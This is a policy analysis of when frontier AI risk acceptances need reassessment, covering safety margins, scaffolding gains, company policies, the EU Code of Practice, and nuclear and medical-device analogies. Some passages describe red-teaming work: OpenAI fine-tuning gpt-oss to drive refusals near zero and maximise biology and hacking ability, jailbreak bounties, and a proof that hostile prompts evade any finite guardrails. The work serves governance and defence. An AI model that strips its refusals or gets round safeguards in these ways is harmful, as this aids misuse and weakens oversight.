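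The conclusion assumes that the tasks resemble the real attack, that the pass mark is in the right place, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Later enhancements undermine the third assumption. The testers showed only that the model could not do the tasks with the methods they used, so a new scaffold or prompting technique can make the claim "the model cannot do this" false. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists how to treat such enhancements as an open question for inability arguments. Enhancements are less of a problem for a control argument, which already assumes that the model could do the harm, although a more capable system may also be better at getting round its safeguards.

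OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI. Because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving, OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. This is right, but it creates a difficulty for inability arguments, which need to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A model that solved three tasks in testing may be able to solve more. A safety margin is meant to allow for this. The developer assumes that effective capability will rise no more than a certain amount above the measured figure, and accepts the risk only if the model would still be safe at that higher level.

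### A fixed configuration or a range of capability

An authority can accept one fixed configuration and require a new review whenever anything differs from that baseline. This is close to the event risk of MIL-STD-882. An inspector can check compliance simply by comparing two lists, without a reliable capability test or an argument about how dangerous a change is. But a company that edits its prompts and tools every week would need constant reviews, mostly of harmless changes, and reviewers might soon stop looking closely. The method also misses any better scaffold that a customer writes.

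The authority can instead accept a range of capability, so that the acceptance holds while effective capability stays below a stated limit. The developer then releases the model only if its measured capability is below that limit by some margin. This margin allows for small changes without a new decision, and for gains that users bring about. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because developers never see all the enhancements in use, and because a hostile state may fine-tune a model on better data than the evaluators have.

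A range's reliability depends on the measurement behind it. Stelling and colleagues also want margins, because dangerous capabilities may arise unexpectedly, but they found that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on setting quantitative capability thresholds. A margin below an unquantified limit, such as "meaningful uplift", has no definite size. A single scale can also miss a new kind of hazard. For example, the score on a written biology test may not reflect the hazard that access to laboratory equipment creates.

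OpenAI's framework leans towards a range, with three tiers of capability for most categories of risk. The company adds "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It has shown similar caution by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. It also documents why it considers the risks acceptable, including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. OpenAI has separate rules for updating its reports on each model.

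Writing down those conditions is the most useful part of OpenAI's procedure for re-acceptance, because later staff then know what to watch for. For instance, a developer might write that its justification assumes no public scaffold more than doubles the model's score on a certain test. The framework is much weaker on the margins, because it gives no figure for any of them, and whether a model has reached a threshold remains a "holistic judgment".

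The two methods suit different fields of the baseline. The developer knows which tools it has connected and which users it has admitted, so it can fix those fields and review every change to them. It can't fix the scaffolds that third parties will write, so it has to allow for them with a margin.

### How two modest gains use up a margin

Suppose a developer measures a model's time horizon on hacking tasks at 4 hours and judges that its acceptance of the risk would no longer hold at 8 hours. The safety margin is then 4 hours, or one doubling of the time horizon.

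In March a better scaffold raises the horizon by 40%, to 5.6 hours. The reviewer approves the change because 2.4 hours of margin remain. In June a larger token budget raises the horizon by another 50%. This gain applies to the model with its new scaffold, so the horizon becomes 5.6 × 1.5 = 8.4 hours, which is over the 8-hour limit. Neither change alone would have exceeded the limit, since the larger token budget would have raised the original model's horizon to only 6 hours.

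Adding the percentages would have hidden the problem, since a 90% gain on 4 hours gives only 7.6 hours. A rule that called for review only when a single change doubled the horizon would have missed it too. The developer has to compare each new state of the system with the original limit and keep a running record of the remaining margin. It should also test the changes together, because gains don't always multiply. A larger token budget may add less to a scaffold that already retries failed steps, while another scaffold may make better use of the extra tokens.

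The margin also has to cover errors in the first measurement. If the testers measured a horizon of 4 hours at acceptance but the true horizon was 5, the first gain would already have raised it to 7 hours and the second to 10.5.

### Estimating later fine-tuning before release

The size of the margin matters most for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall released copies if the margin turns out to be too small. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing before such a release should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models.

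OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model with the company's best internal training methods. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

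The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", so it served as a reference point known to be below the limit. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, fine-tuning made little difference, and no version of the model solved any simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that the model had not reached High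 in either field, and the findings contributed to the decision to release it.

A baseline needs more than scores, as two details of the study show. On one test about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' 20%. An official who saw only the zero might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. The researchers also tested a near-final version of the model, so their figures are not exactly comparable with those OpenAI published for the release version.

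Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the full ability of gpt-oss, because their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which makes those models look weaker than they could be. This exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have, so it does not undermine the finding that the model added little. More seriously, the study used 2025 methods and models, and later attackers can use newer ones.

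METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR noted that the study left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, as well as cases such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. It also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see the model's scores but cannot work out the safety margin.

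Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in comparing a model with its rivals. A series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to the High level even if no single release is a clear step beyond the last. If several companies each measure their models only against the best one already available, the reference point rises with every release, whereas an absolute limit would stay fixed.

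### A vocabulary for change records

Once a baseline exists, the developer has to describe later changes so that people can compare them. Terms such as "fine-tuning" are too loose for this. The taxonomy that Afdideh and colleagues published in August 2026 is more exact. It describes each technique along six dimensions, which a developer can also use to describe a change it has made. The table applies them to three changes to a language model.

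| Dimension | A small module trained on a few hundred labelled examples | An edit to the system prompt | More computing effort per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what changes? | Parameters | Text supplied to the model | Search during use |
| Goal: why make the change? | Specialisation in a task | Control of behaviour | Better reasoning |
| Data: what does it need? | A small labelled set | Instructions only | Instructions only |
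| Persistence: how long does it last? | Permanently | Until the next edit | For one session |
| Scope: how much of the model does it affect? | A removable module | Input and output only | Input and output only |
| Model type: what kind of model is it? | Language model | Language model | Language model |

Persistence is the most useful of these dimensions for deciding what belongs in the baseline. A user's prompt disappears after the session, but Afdideh and colleagues count a production system prompt and the document collections that a model searches as versioned parts of the system, so editing either is a change event even though the parameters stay the same. They also advise recording the persistence of the parameters separately from that of the surrounding system. In the example of the raised token limit, each long run has no lasting effect, but the new limit applies to every later user.

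Afdideh and colleagues deliberately leave output filters, moderation and human review out of their taxonomy, although they accept that changes to these may matter to regulators. The taxonomy also doesn't measure how much more a model can do after a change, or determine whether the change needs fresh approval. A change record for re-acceptance therefore also needs entries for safeguards, permissions, user groups, the capability measured before and after the change, and the remaining safety margin.

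## Deciding when to reassess

The developer also has to decide when to compare the system in use with its baseline. Paragraphs 4.3.7 and 4.3.8 of MIL-STD-882 tie reassessment to events and findings and set no calendar interval. This approach suits a programme office that controls the design and hears from its users. An AI developer may never hear about a scaffold a customer has written, so it can't rely on events alone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies state how often they will evaluate their models.

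### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change | Training compute quadruples | The developer's own updates, before release if it measures in time | Gains from scaffolds, prompts and tools that the developer's measurements leave out |
| Date | Six months have passed | Slow gains that nobody announced | Anything that happens between two reviews, until the next one |
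| New evidence | An outside team publishes a better prompting technique | Abilities that earlier tests missed, including in similar models | Techniques that their inventors keep secret, or that nobody at the company reads about |
| Incident | A criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network | Dangers that every test missed | Dangers that have not yet caused harm, and attacks that nobody traces to the model |

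Suppose a developer accepts the hacking risk of a hosted model on 1 January, and on 1 February someone outside the company publishes a scaffold that takes the model past the accepted limit. A rule that requires tests after every training run doesn't apply, because nobody has retrained the model. A review every six months finds the gain on 1 July, five months late. A rule that requires reassessment on new evidence applies once someone at the company reads about the scaffold, which might happen the next day or not at all. A rule that requires reassessment after an incident applies only once a criminal has used the scaffold and an investigator has traced the attack to the model.

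Measured triggers are partly circular, because they are meant to determine when a developer tests, but the developer can't know how far capability has risen until it tests. In practice, the developer tracks something easy to measure that usually rises with capability, such as training compute or the score on a general benchmark. These measures miss any capability gained from a customer's new scaffold, because training is over and the developer's own benchmark runs don't include the scaffold.

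A scheduled review happens even if nobody has measured or noticed a change, so it is the best protection against slow, unannounced gains. However, those gains go unassessed until the next review. If gains arrive at random, the average wait is half the interval, or about six weeks with reviews every three months and three months with reviews every six. Shorter intervals reduce the wait but leave less time to do each review well, as Anthropic found with its first policy.

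### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, published in September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation used in training and the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both quadruples it.

The early policy also called for a sixfold safety margin below each dangerous capability threshold. Suppose a test showed that a model would need six times its effective compute to reach the threshold. By the next compute-based test, at four times the effective compute, only a factor of 1.5 would be left to cover gains from fine-tuning, tools and prompts in the meantime. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a factor of 5. Anthropic's tests would already have included some of these techniques,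 but a single new one could still use up the remaining margin. The three-month interval was therefore an important part of the rule.

It was also hard to keep. Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. The most recent evaluations at the time had finished three days late because the teams wanted more time for elicitation. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. These omissions matter much more than the delay, since step-by-step prompting alone can raise a model's scores considerably. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. In one subject, the evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and the company relied on rough predictions instead.

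According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Anthropic said the earlier three-month interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the earlier fixed sixfold margin because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure.

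The new interval covered gains that need no new training run. It was still based on time rather than capability, so six months of minor prompt changes led to a reassessment no later than six months of major advances in scaffolding. Doubling the interval also doubled the time an enhancement could go untested, which called for a larger margin just as Anthropic stopped specifying one. The longer interval may still have been worthwhile. A rushed test that misses an ability is worse than a late test that finds it, because the rushed test also gives the responsible official false confidence.

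Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The fourfold rule has gone. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a single model in two situations:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public
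- within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment (the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model already analysed

### Where version 3.4 leaves a gap

A better scaffold or prompting technique can make a public model more capable without Anthropic deploying anything, so the rule for public models does not apply. Anthropic would apparently not assess the gain until its next Risk Report. An update to the model's parameters might count as a deployment, depending on how Anthropic interprets its own wording.

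The wait can be as long as about seven months. A Risk Report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic doesn't promise complete information about anything later. The report may omit a gain discovered the day after that date, and the next report may not appear for another six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is from August, so the next one could come out as late as February 2027.

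A company can also miss an increase in risk if it compares a model with every model it has already analysed. Suppose it has analysed a strong model that only vetted customers may use, with a time horizon of 20 hours on hacking tasks. It also sells a cheaper model to the public, with a horizon of 4 hours. A new scaffold raises the cheaper model's horizon to 12 hours. Even if the company released the cheaper model again with the scaffold built in, it would still be less capable than the strong model, so no analysis would be due. But the company may have accepted the strong model's risk because so few people could use it, and that reasoning does not apply to a public product. The right comparison is with the cheaper model's own baseline.

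A rule tied to public deployment also depends on how often a company releases models. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep pace with development. The pause avoids new risks, but the rule for public models will rarely apply during the pause. Meanwhile, customers and researchers can keep finding better ways to use the models already released, and only the scheduled reports are sure to cover those gains.

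For internal models, the 30 days start when the company determines that a model's risks are significantly greater. Version 3.4 sets no deadline for that determination, so a company could take three months to decide, publish 29 days later and still comply in full. The determination also depends on what the company chooses to judge. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements that Anthropic made in November about its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In the document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. In a securities filing the next day, it said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner noted that both statements could be true. A stricter rule would start the 30 days at the first test result or report that raised the question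 of greater risk, because that date is on record.

The policy sets a minimum, and Anthropic can publish an analysis at any time. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, and European rules cover some of the cases that version 3.4 leaves until the next report.

### The EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's version of it

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission starts enforcing them on 2 August 2026 and can then request information or recall a model.

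Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code lists five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has come about that the company had named in advance as one under which the justification would fail.
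- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (the tools and access it has) have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing effort per answer.
- People use the model differently, or have built it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, greatly improve testing methods or show in some other way that the assessment was inaccurate.

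This list comes closer to MIL-STD-882 than any of the company policies do. It covers changes in design, use and knowledge, experience with similar models, and every route by which a released model can gain effective capability. The list's last item applies if an outside team gets far more capability out of an unchanged model than the developer's testers did. How large a change must be to count as "material" is a separate question.

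The deadline depends on the kind of change. Before putting a deliberately changed model on the market, the company must finish the full risk assessment and the report. This resembles the defence rule that an official must accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it. In all other cases, the company has a reasonable time after it becomes aware of the grounds for reassessment. For discoveries, the period can only start when the company becomes aware, but this gives a company that monitors carelessly more time than one that monitors well.

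The Code also requires a signatory to provide an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. No update is required if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if the signatory will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed.

OpenAI's framework follows the Code closely but is less demanding in places. Every six months OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report, whereas the Code requires the update itself unless an exception applies. OpenAI's version of the first exception mentions only capabilities, so a model with the same skills but much wider access to tools might qualify for it. OpenAI's examples of grounds for an update are further training, riskier uses, integration into its own systems and serious incidents.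 It omits larger computing budgets, better testing methods and incidents with other companies' models. The general duty to update a report whose basis has failed still covers these cases, but staff looking for a trigger are likely to start with the examples.

### When the next model is always a month away

The exception for when a more capable model is due within a month makes sense if releases are rare. A company shouldn't have to spend three weeks on a report about a model it is about to replace when the same people could be testing the new one.

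The exception applies more often when releases are closer together. If a company releases a stronger model every 90 days and the six-month date falls at random, the next release is less than 30 days away, and the exception applies, about a third of the time. With releases every 45 days, it applies two thirds of the time. With releases every 30 days or less, it always applies, and the company never has to make a scheduled update. The older model may also drop out of the group of "most capable" models, which ends the six-monthly duty.

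The new model gets a full assessment before release, which offers some protection. If the stronger model is acceptable with certain safeguards, a weaker one with the same safeguards and users probably is too. This inference fails if the older model has weaker filters, costs much less to run or has users whom the company never vetted. It also fails for open-weight models, because copies remain in use after successors are released.

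The Code's exception applies only to the six-monthly update, so a company that learns of a dangerous capability gain must still act. But the schedule exists to catch gains that nobody has noticed, and the exception removes that protection for the companies whose models are changing fastest. OpenAI's wording also depends on what the company plans to release, and its framework has no rule for a delayed release. A tighter exception would lapse after 30 days if the new model had not appeared, and would require the new model's report to reassess any older model still on sale.

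### Cheap tests between full assessments

Full assessments are expensive, so the Code also asks signatories for lighter-touch evaluations at suitable points in a model's life. These can be automated and don't have to meet the technical standards for a full evaluation. A company can schedule them by date, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computing power used per answer or access to tools. OpenAI says it may run such tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. The second condition is met only if someone already suspects a change, whereas a monthly test would also uncover changes that nobody suspects.

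A cheap test's set-up determines what it can detect. If the developer reruns last year's tasks with last year's scaffold and token limit, it will detect a change in the model's parameters. If the parameters are the same, the score will differ only by chance, even if other people have become much better at using the model. The developer therefore needs two runs. One repeats the recorded set-up and shows whether the model has changed. The other uses the best scaffold now available and the largest budget users can now afford, and shows whether effective capability has changed.

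Chance also limits how small a change the test can detect. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, about one pair of runs in twenty will differ by 14 points or more even if the model hasn't changed. Repeating every task five times reduces that difference to about 6 points. A developer that sets its trigger at 5 points and runs each task once will mostly be reacting to chance variation.

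Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes tests that take little effort in its main rule for when to reassess a model. Under version 3.1, from April, Google assesses a new frontier model against a list of dangerous capability levels before the first external release. It requires another assessment of a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the increase could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. To determine this, Google checks versions of the model after each post-training run, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may add lighter versions of its tests for specific dangers.

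Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels. These are meant to give enough warning that a model doesn't reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may lower the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. The safety margin and the testing interval need to be set together, because a longer interval requires a larger margin. If a model's time horizon doubles every six months, a developer that tests twice a year needs a margin of one doubling, while one that tests every three months needs half a doubling.

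A model that reaches an alert threshold doesn't automatically get stronger safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable, its response may include moving the threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed. But if Google moves the threshold every time a model reaches it, the threshold no longer provides any protection, so the company should record each move and the reasons.

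Google's routine check follows its own training runs, so it misses gains from other people's scaffolds. Google tries to compensate by testing with the scaffolding and computing effort it expects others to use, and by monitoring the model after release. The two-part test also considers only capability, not who has access. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google gave Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, a restricted release instead of a public one. If a company later opens such a model to everyone without altering it, the test doesn't require a new assessment, even though the user group has changed. Google would still have a reason to reassess, because it considers the scope of a release when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

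### Noticing changes that nobody announced

Rules that call for reassessment after new evidence or an incident work only if the information reaches someone who knows which risks the developer accepted. OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident through automated monitoring, its own staff, user feedback, regulators, the press, or reviews of activity on and off its platform. These channels can also reveal a rise in capability, although they are better at finding misuse.

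Developers can monitor only their own servers, and privacy agreements restrict monitoring even there. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that some attackers use access credentials stolen from such customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic planned to store the data in cloud systems that the customer controls and look for misuse there. It planned to phase this in from autumn 2026 and let eligible customers keep zero data retention until the new system was ready.

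To monitor for changes in capability, a developer could track the length of unattended runs, the number of tools per request and the share of long tasks that succeed, and compare each with its baseline. A sharp rise in any of them suggests that people are using the model in a way the testers didn't try. A filter for forbidden requests won't detect this kind of change, such as customers starting to leave the model working alone for ten hours at a time.

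User reports are less helpful for spotting dangerous new capabilities than for spotting faults in a truck, because a criminal whose scaffold works won't report it the way a driver reports a brake fire. Honest users complain when a model gets worse but seldom report that it has become better at something dangerous. User reports are more useful for spotting changes that the developer made without telling users. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can rerun a fixed set of its own tasks every week and ask the developer what changed if the results shift suddenly.

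Outside testers are the most likely to find an ability that the developer missed, because they bring different methods. When AISI published its results on larger token budgets, every developer that had tested with small budgets had a reason to revisit its own findings. A developer can also pay outsiders to look, as Anthropic does through bug bounties for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic also set out to build an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty hunters together. It compared the system with bounties held between April and September 2026 and recorded the goal as completed in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Such a system can search every day instead of waiting for the next bounty. But the comparison covered only filters against biological weapons, and it could not include attackers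 who would rather use a jailbreak than report it.

### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, and presented it as a reason to give up "one and done" security for AI systems. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

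In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) treats guardrails as a program that confirms any statement whose proof it can verify. He argues that a policy must forbid infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

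Suppose the checker could confirm one of these statements for any *n*. A simple program could then search all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirmed one, and output that prompt. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, which is only 20 bits when *n* is one million. For large enough *n*, the program would be far shorter than *n* bits, yet it would output a prompt that, according to the statement, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm the statement, even though it is true. Vassilev gives a similar argument for real models, which limit the length of prompts but still accept too many for anyone to test them all.

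Vassilev concludes from this that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. That step is weaker than the rest, because the unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without proving that. For example, a filter that refused all input would stop every attack, though it would make the model useless. Experience supports the practical conclusion better. For example, in a 2025 study that Vassilev cites, prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

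Even if its conclusion is entirely correct, the proof shows only that the probability of a successful attack is never zero. An official who accepts a risk under MIL-STD-882 does not assume that the risk is zero, so the proof does not invalidate that acceptance. It does rule out the claim that a system is secure against all future prompts because it passed its tests. The proof has no bearing on how fast a model's capabilities grow, how often to reassess them or how hard the next successful attack will be to find, and it gives attackers no method for finding one.

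NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. To detect when the safeguards fall short of that aim, a developer can record how much effort its testers needed to break them before release. If testers needed 200 hours and an outsider later needs three, the safeguards are much weaker than they seemed when the official accepted the risk, and the developer has grounds to reassess it even if no one has been harmed yet.

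## Sorting the changes that need a new acceptance

When a developer changes a model, someone has to decide whether the existing risk acceptance still covers it. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882 addresses this in Task 304, an optional task for contractors. The contractor applies the whole safety process to every engineering change proposal and every change notice, temporary or permanent. It looks for new hazards, existing hazards that the change might alter, and chances to remove a hazard while the design is already being changed. It also reviews each report of a hardware or software defect and each request to depart from a requirement.

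Including temporary changes is sensible. If a product team raises a model's token limit for a weekend trial, anyone who wants to misuse the model can use the higher limit that weekend.

Task 304 binds a contractor only if the contract names it. If the contract doesn't, the programme office must still consider changes after the system enters service, under paragraph 4.3.8, but the contractor has no specific duty to analyse each proposed change. An AI company that sells to the public would have to write the duty into its own policy.

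Reviewing every change is harder for a model than for a truck. Suppose a developer makes 20 changes a week to a hosted model's prompts, tools, filters and parameters, or 1,040 a year. If each review takes three working days, about 14 people could do the work, which a large company can afford. Testing is the bigger problem, because the results of a three-week full assessment would already be 60 changes out of date. And if the product has ten features that each customer can switch on or off, it can run in 1,024 configurations at once.

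Task 304 requires a review of each change but not a new risk acceptance for each. A developer needs a quick and reliable way to pick out the few changes that should go to the risk acceptance authority. Nuclear regulators, medical regulators and the Defense Department's weapons policy offer three ways to do this.

### Changes to a nuclear plant

Since 1962, US nuclear operators have been allowed to make some plant changes without asking the regulator first, under a rule now called 10 CFR 50.59. They compare each proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand accidents. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides this review into steps.

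1. **Applicability.** The operator checks whether a more specific regulation governs the change, and whether the change would alter the technical specifications written into the licence. If it would alter them, the operator needs a licence amendment however small the effect.
2. **Screening.** The operator checks whether the change affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function works. A revised calculation can count as a change even if nobody touches the equipment.
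3. **Evaluation.** The operator compares the change with eight criteria. If it meets any one of them, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before going ahead.

The criteria translate fairly well to AI models. The right-hand column gives possible counterparts.

| A reactor change needs approval if it would cause | A counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident | Attempts at a known kind of misuse succeed more often |
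| More than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions | A filter or monitor fails more often |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of a known accident | The same misuse does more damage |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction | A filter failure lets through more dangerous help |
| The possibility of a different type of accident | A new tool allows a kind of harm that nobody assessed |
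| The possibility of a malfunction with a different result | A monitor that used to miss attacks starts to leak customers' data |
| A design limit for a barrier against radioactive release to be exceeded or altered | The developer loosens a limit that the acceptance relied on |
| A departure from the evaluation method behind the safety analysis | Evaluators replace the test that supported the acceptance |

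The operator alone decides whether a change meets a criterion, and the NRC decides on the amendment if one is needed. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* requires the operator to keep a written evaluation explaining why each change needed no approval. The operator must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and those of changed procedures and tests for five years. It must also send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore discover a wrong decision two years late. That delay is tolerable for a reactor, but several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

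The last criterion in the table deserves more attention from AI developers than it gets. A company that swaps a hard test for an easier one can report a steady score while the model becomes more capable. Under 50.59, an operator may change its evaluation method without approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that purpose.

The NRC proposed to relax this in July 2026. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the proposal, which would let operators change some methods themselves if they had an acceptable programme for verifying the methods and quantifying their uncertainty. Few AI developers could meet that condition, because there is no agreed way to state how much of a model's capability an elicitation effort may have missed.

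### What counts as a minimal increase

Before 1999 an operator needed approval if a change "may" increase the probability or consequences of an accident. Strictly read, this covered any increase at all, and the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) concluded that it burdened the industry without a clear safety benefit. The new version allowed minimal increases. For the consequences of an accident, which the NRC measures as a radiation dose, it gave a formula:

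largest allowed increase = 10% × (regulatory limit − current calculated dose)

The new dose must also stay within a lower guideline value that the NRC has set for some accidents. In one of the NRC's examples, the limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid and the guideline is 75. A change that raises the dose from 50 to 70 rem needs no approval, because the increase of 20 is less than 10% of the remaining 250. A change from 25 to 65 does need approval, because 40 is more than 10% of 275. The second change needs approval even though it results in a lower dose, because the rule limits the size of each increase as well as the final dose. The allowed increase shrinks as the dose approaches the limit. If the calculated dose to control-room staff is 4 rem and the limit is 5, the operator may add only 0.1 rem without approval.

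In comments attached to the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), committee member Graham Wallis wrote that a succession of 10% reductions eventually brings the margin effectively to zero. Operators judge each change against the plant as it currently stands, so each reduction applies to the margin left by the previous one. After seven reductions of the maximum 10%, less than half of the original margin remains, and after 22, less than a tenth.

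The committee as a whole recommended issuing the rule, though it found the choice of 10% insufficiently justified. Some members thought the guideline values gave enough protection. They were right about accidents that have such a value, since a guideline of 75 rem keeps three quarters of a 300-rem limit as margin however many steps the operator takes, but Wallis's objection still applies to accidents without one.

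He also pointed out that engineers keep a margin because their predictions are uncertain, so reducing it makes sense only when the uncertainty has fallen. He knew of no argument that the uncertainty had fallen. AI developers have an even weaker case for reducing their margins, because those margins have to cover scaffolds and prompts that nobody has invented yet.

The choice of percentage also matters less than what it is a percentage of. For accident frequency, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had proposed treating an increase of up to 10% of the existing frequency as minimal. Under that rule, the allowed increase grows with the risk, and eight successive increases of 10% more than double the frequency. If the allowed increase is instead a share of the remaining margin, it shrinks as the risk nears the limit.

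### Plans for changing medical devices

Makers of medical devices that contain AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, which asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future changes along with the device. The FDA describes these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is guidance and not legally binding.

1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make.
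2. It writes a protocol for making them. In the FDA's December 2024 text of the guidance, the protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the software, evaluate its performance and release the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how it will reduce the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device.
5. The manufacturer makes a planned change, follows the protocol and releases the update without a new application.

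IMDRF (2025), a forum of medical device regulators from several countries, says the protocol must contain acceptance criteria fixed in advance. This prevents a manufacturer from seeing a disappointing result and then deciding it is good enough. IMDRF intends the plans for changes that would otherwise need prior authorisation.

Suppose a hospital uses software that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. The maker has an authorised plan to retrain it on new patient records, as long as false alarms fall and the software still catches at least 95% of emergencies. A version that catches 96% with fewer false alarms can go straight to hospitals. If the retrained software can also predict emergencies an hour ahead, the maker can't advertise and sell that function under the plan, because the plan doesn't describe it.

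The FDA decides what the plan may contain, and the manufacturer decides whether each update fits it. The evidence is the authorised plan and the manufacturer's records of following it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also sets out labelling and quality-system duties, and when a modification still requires a new submission.

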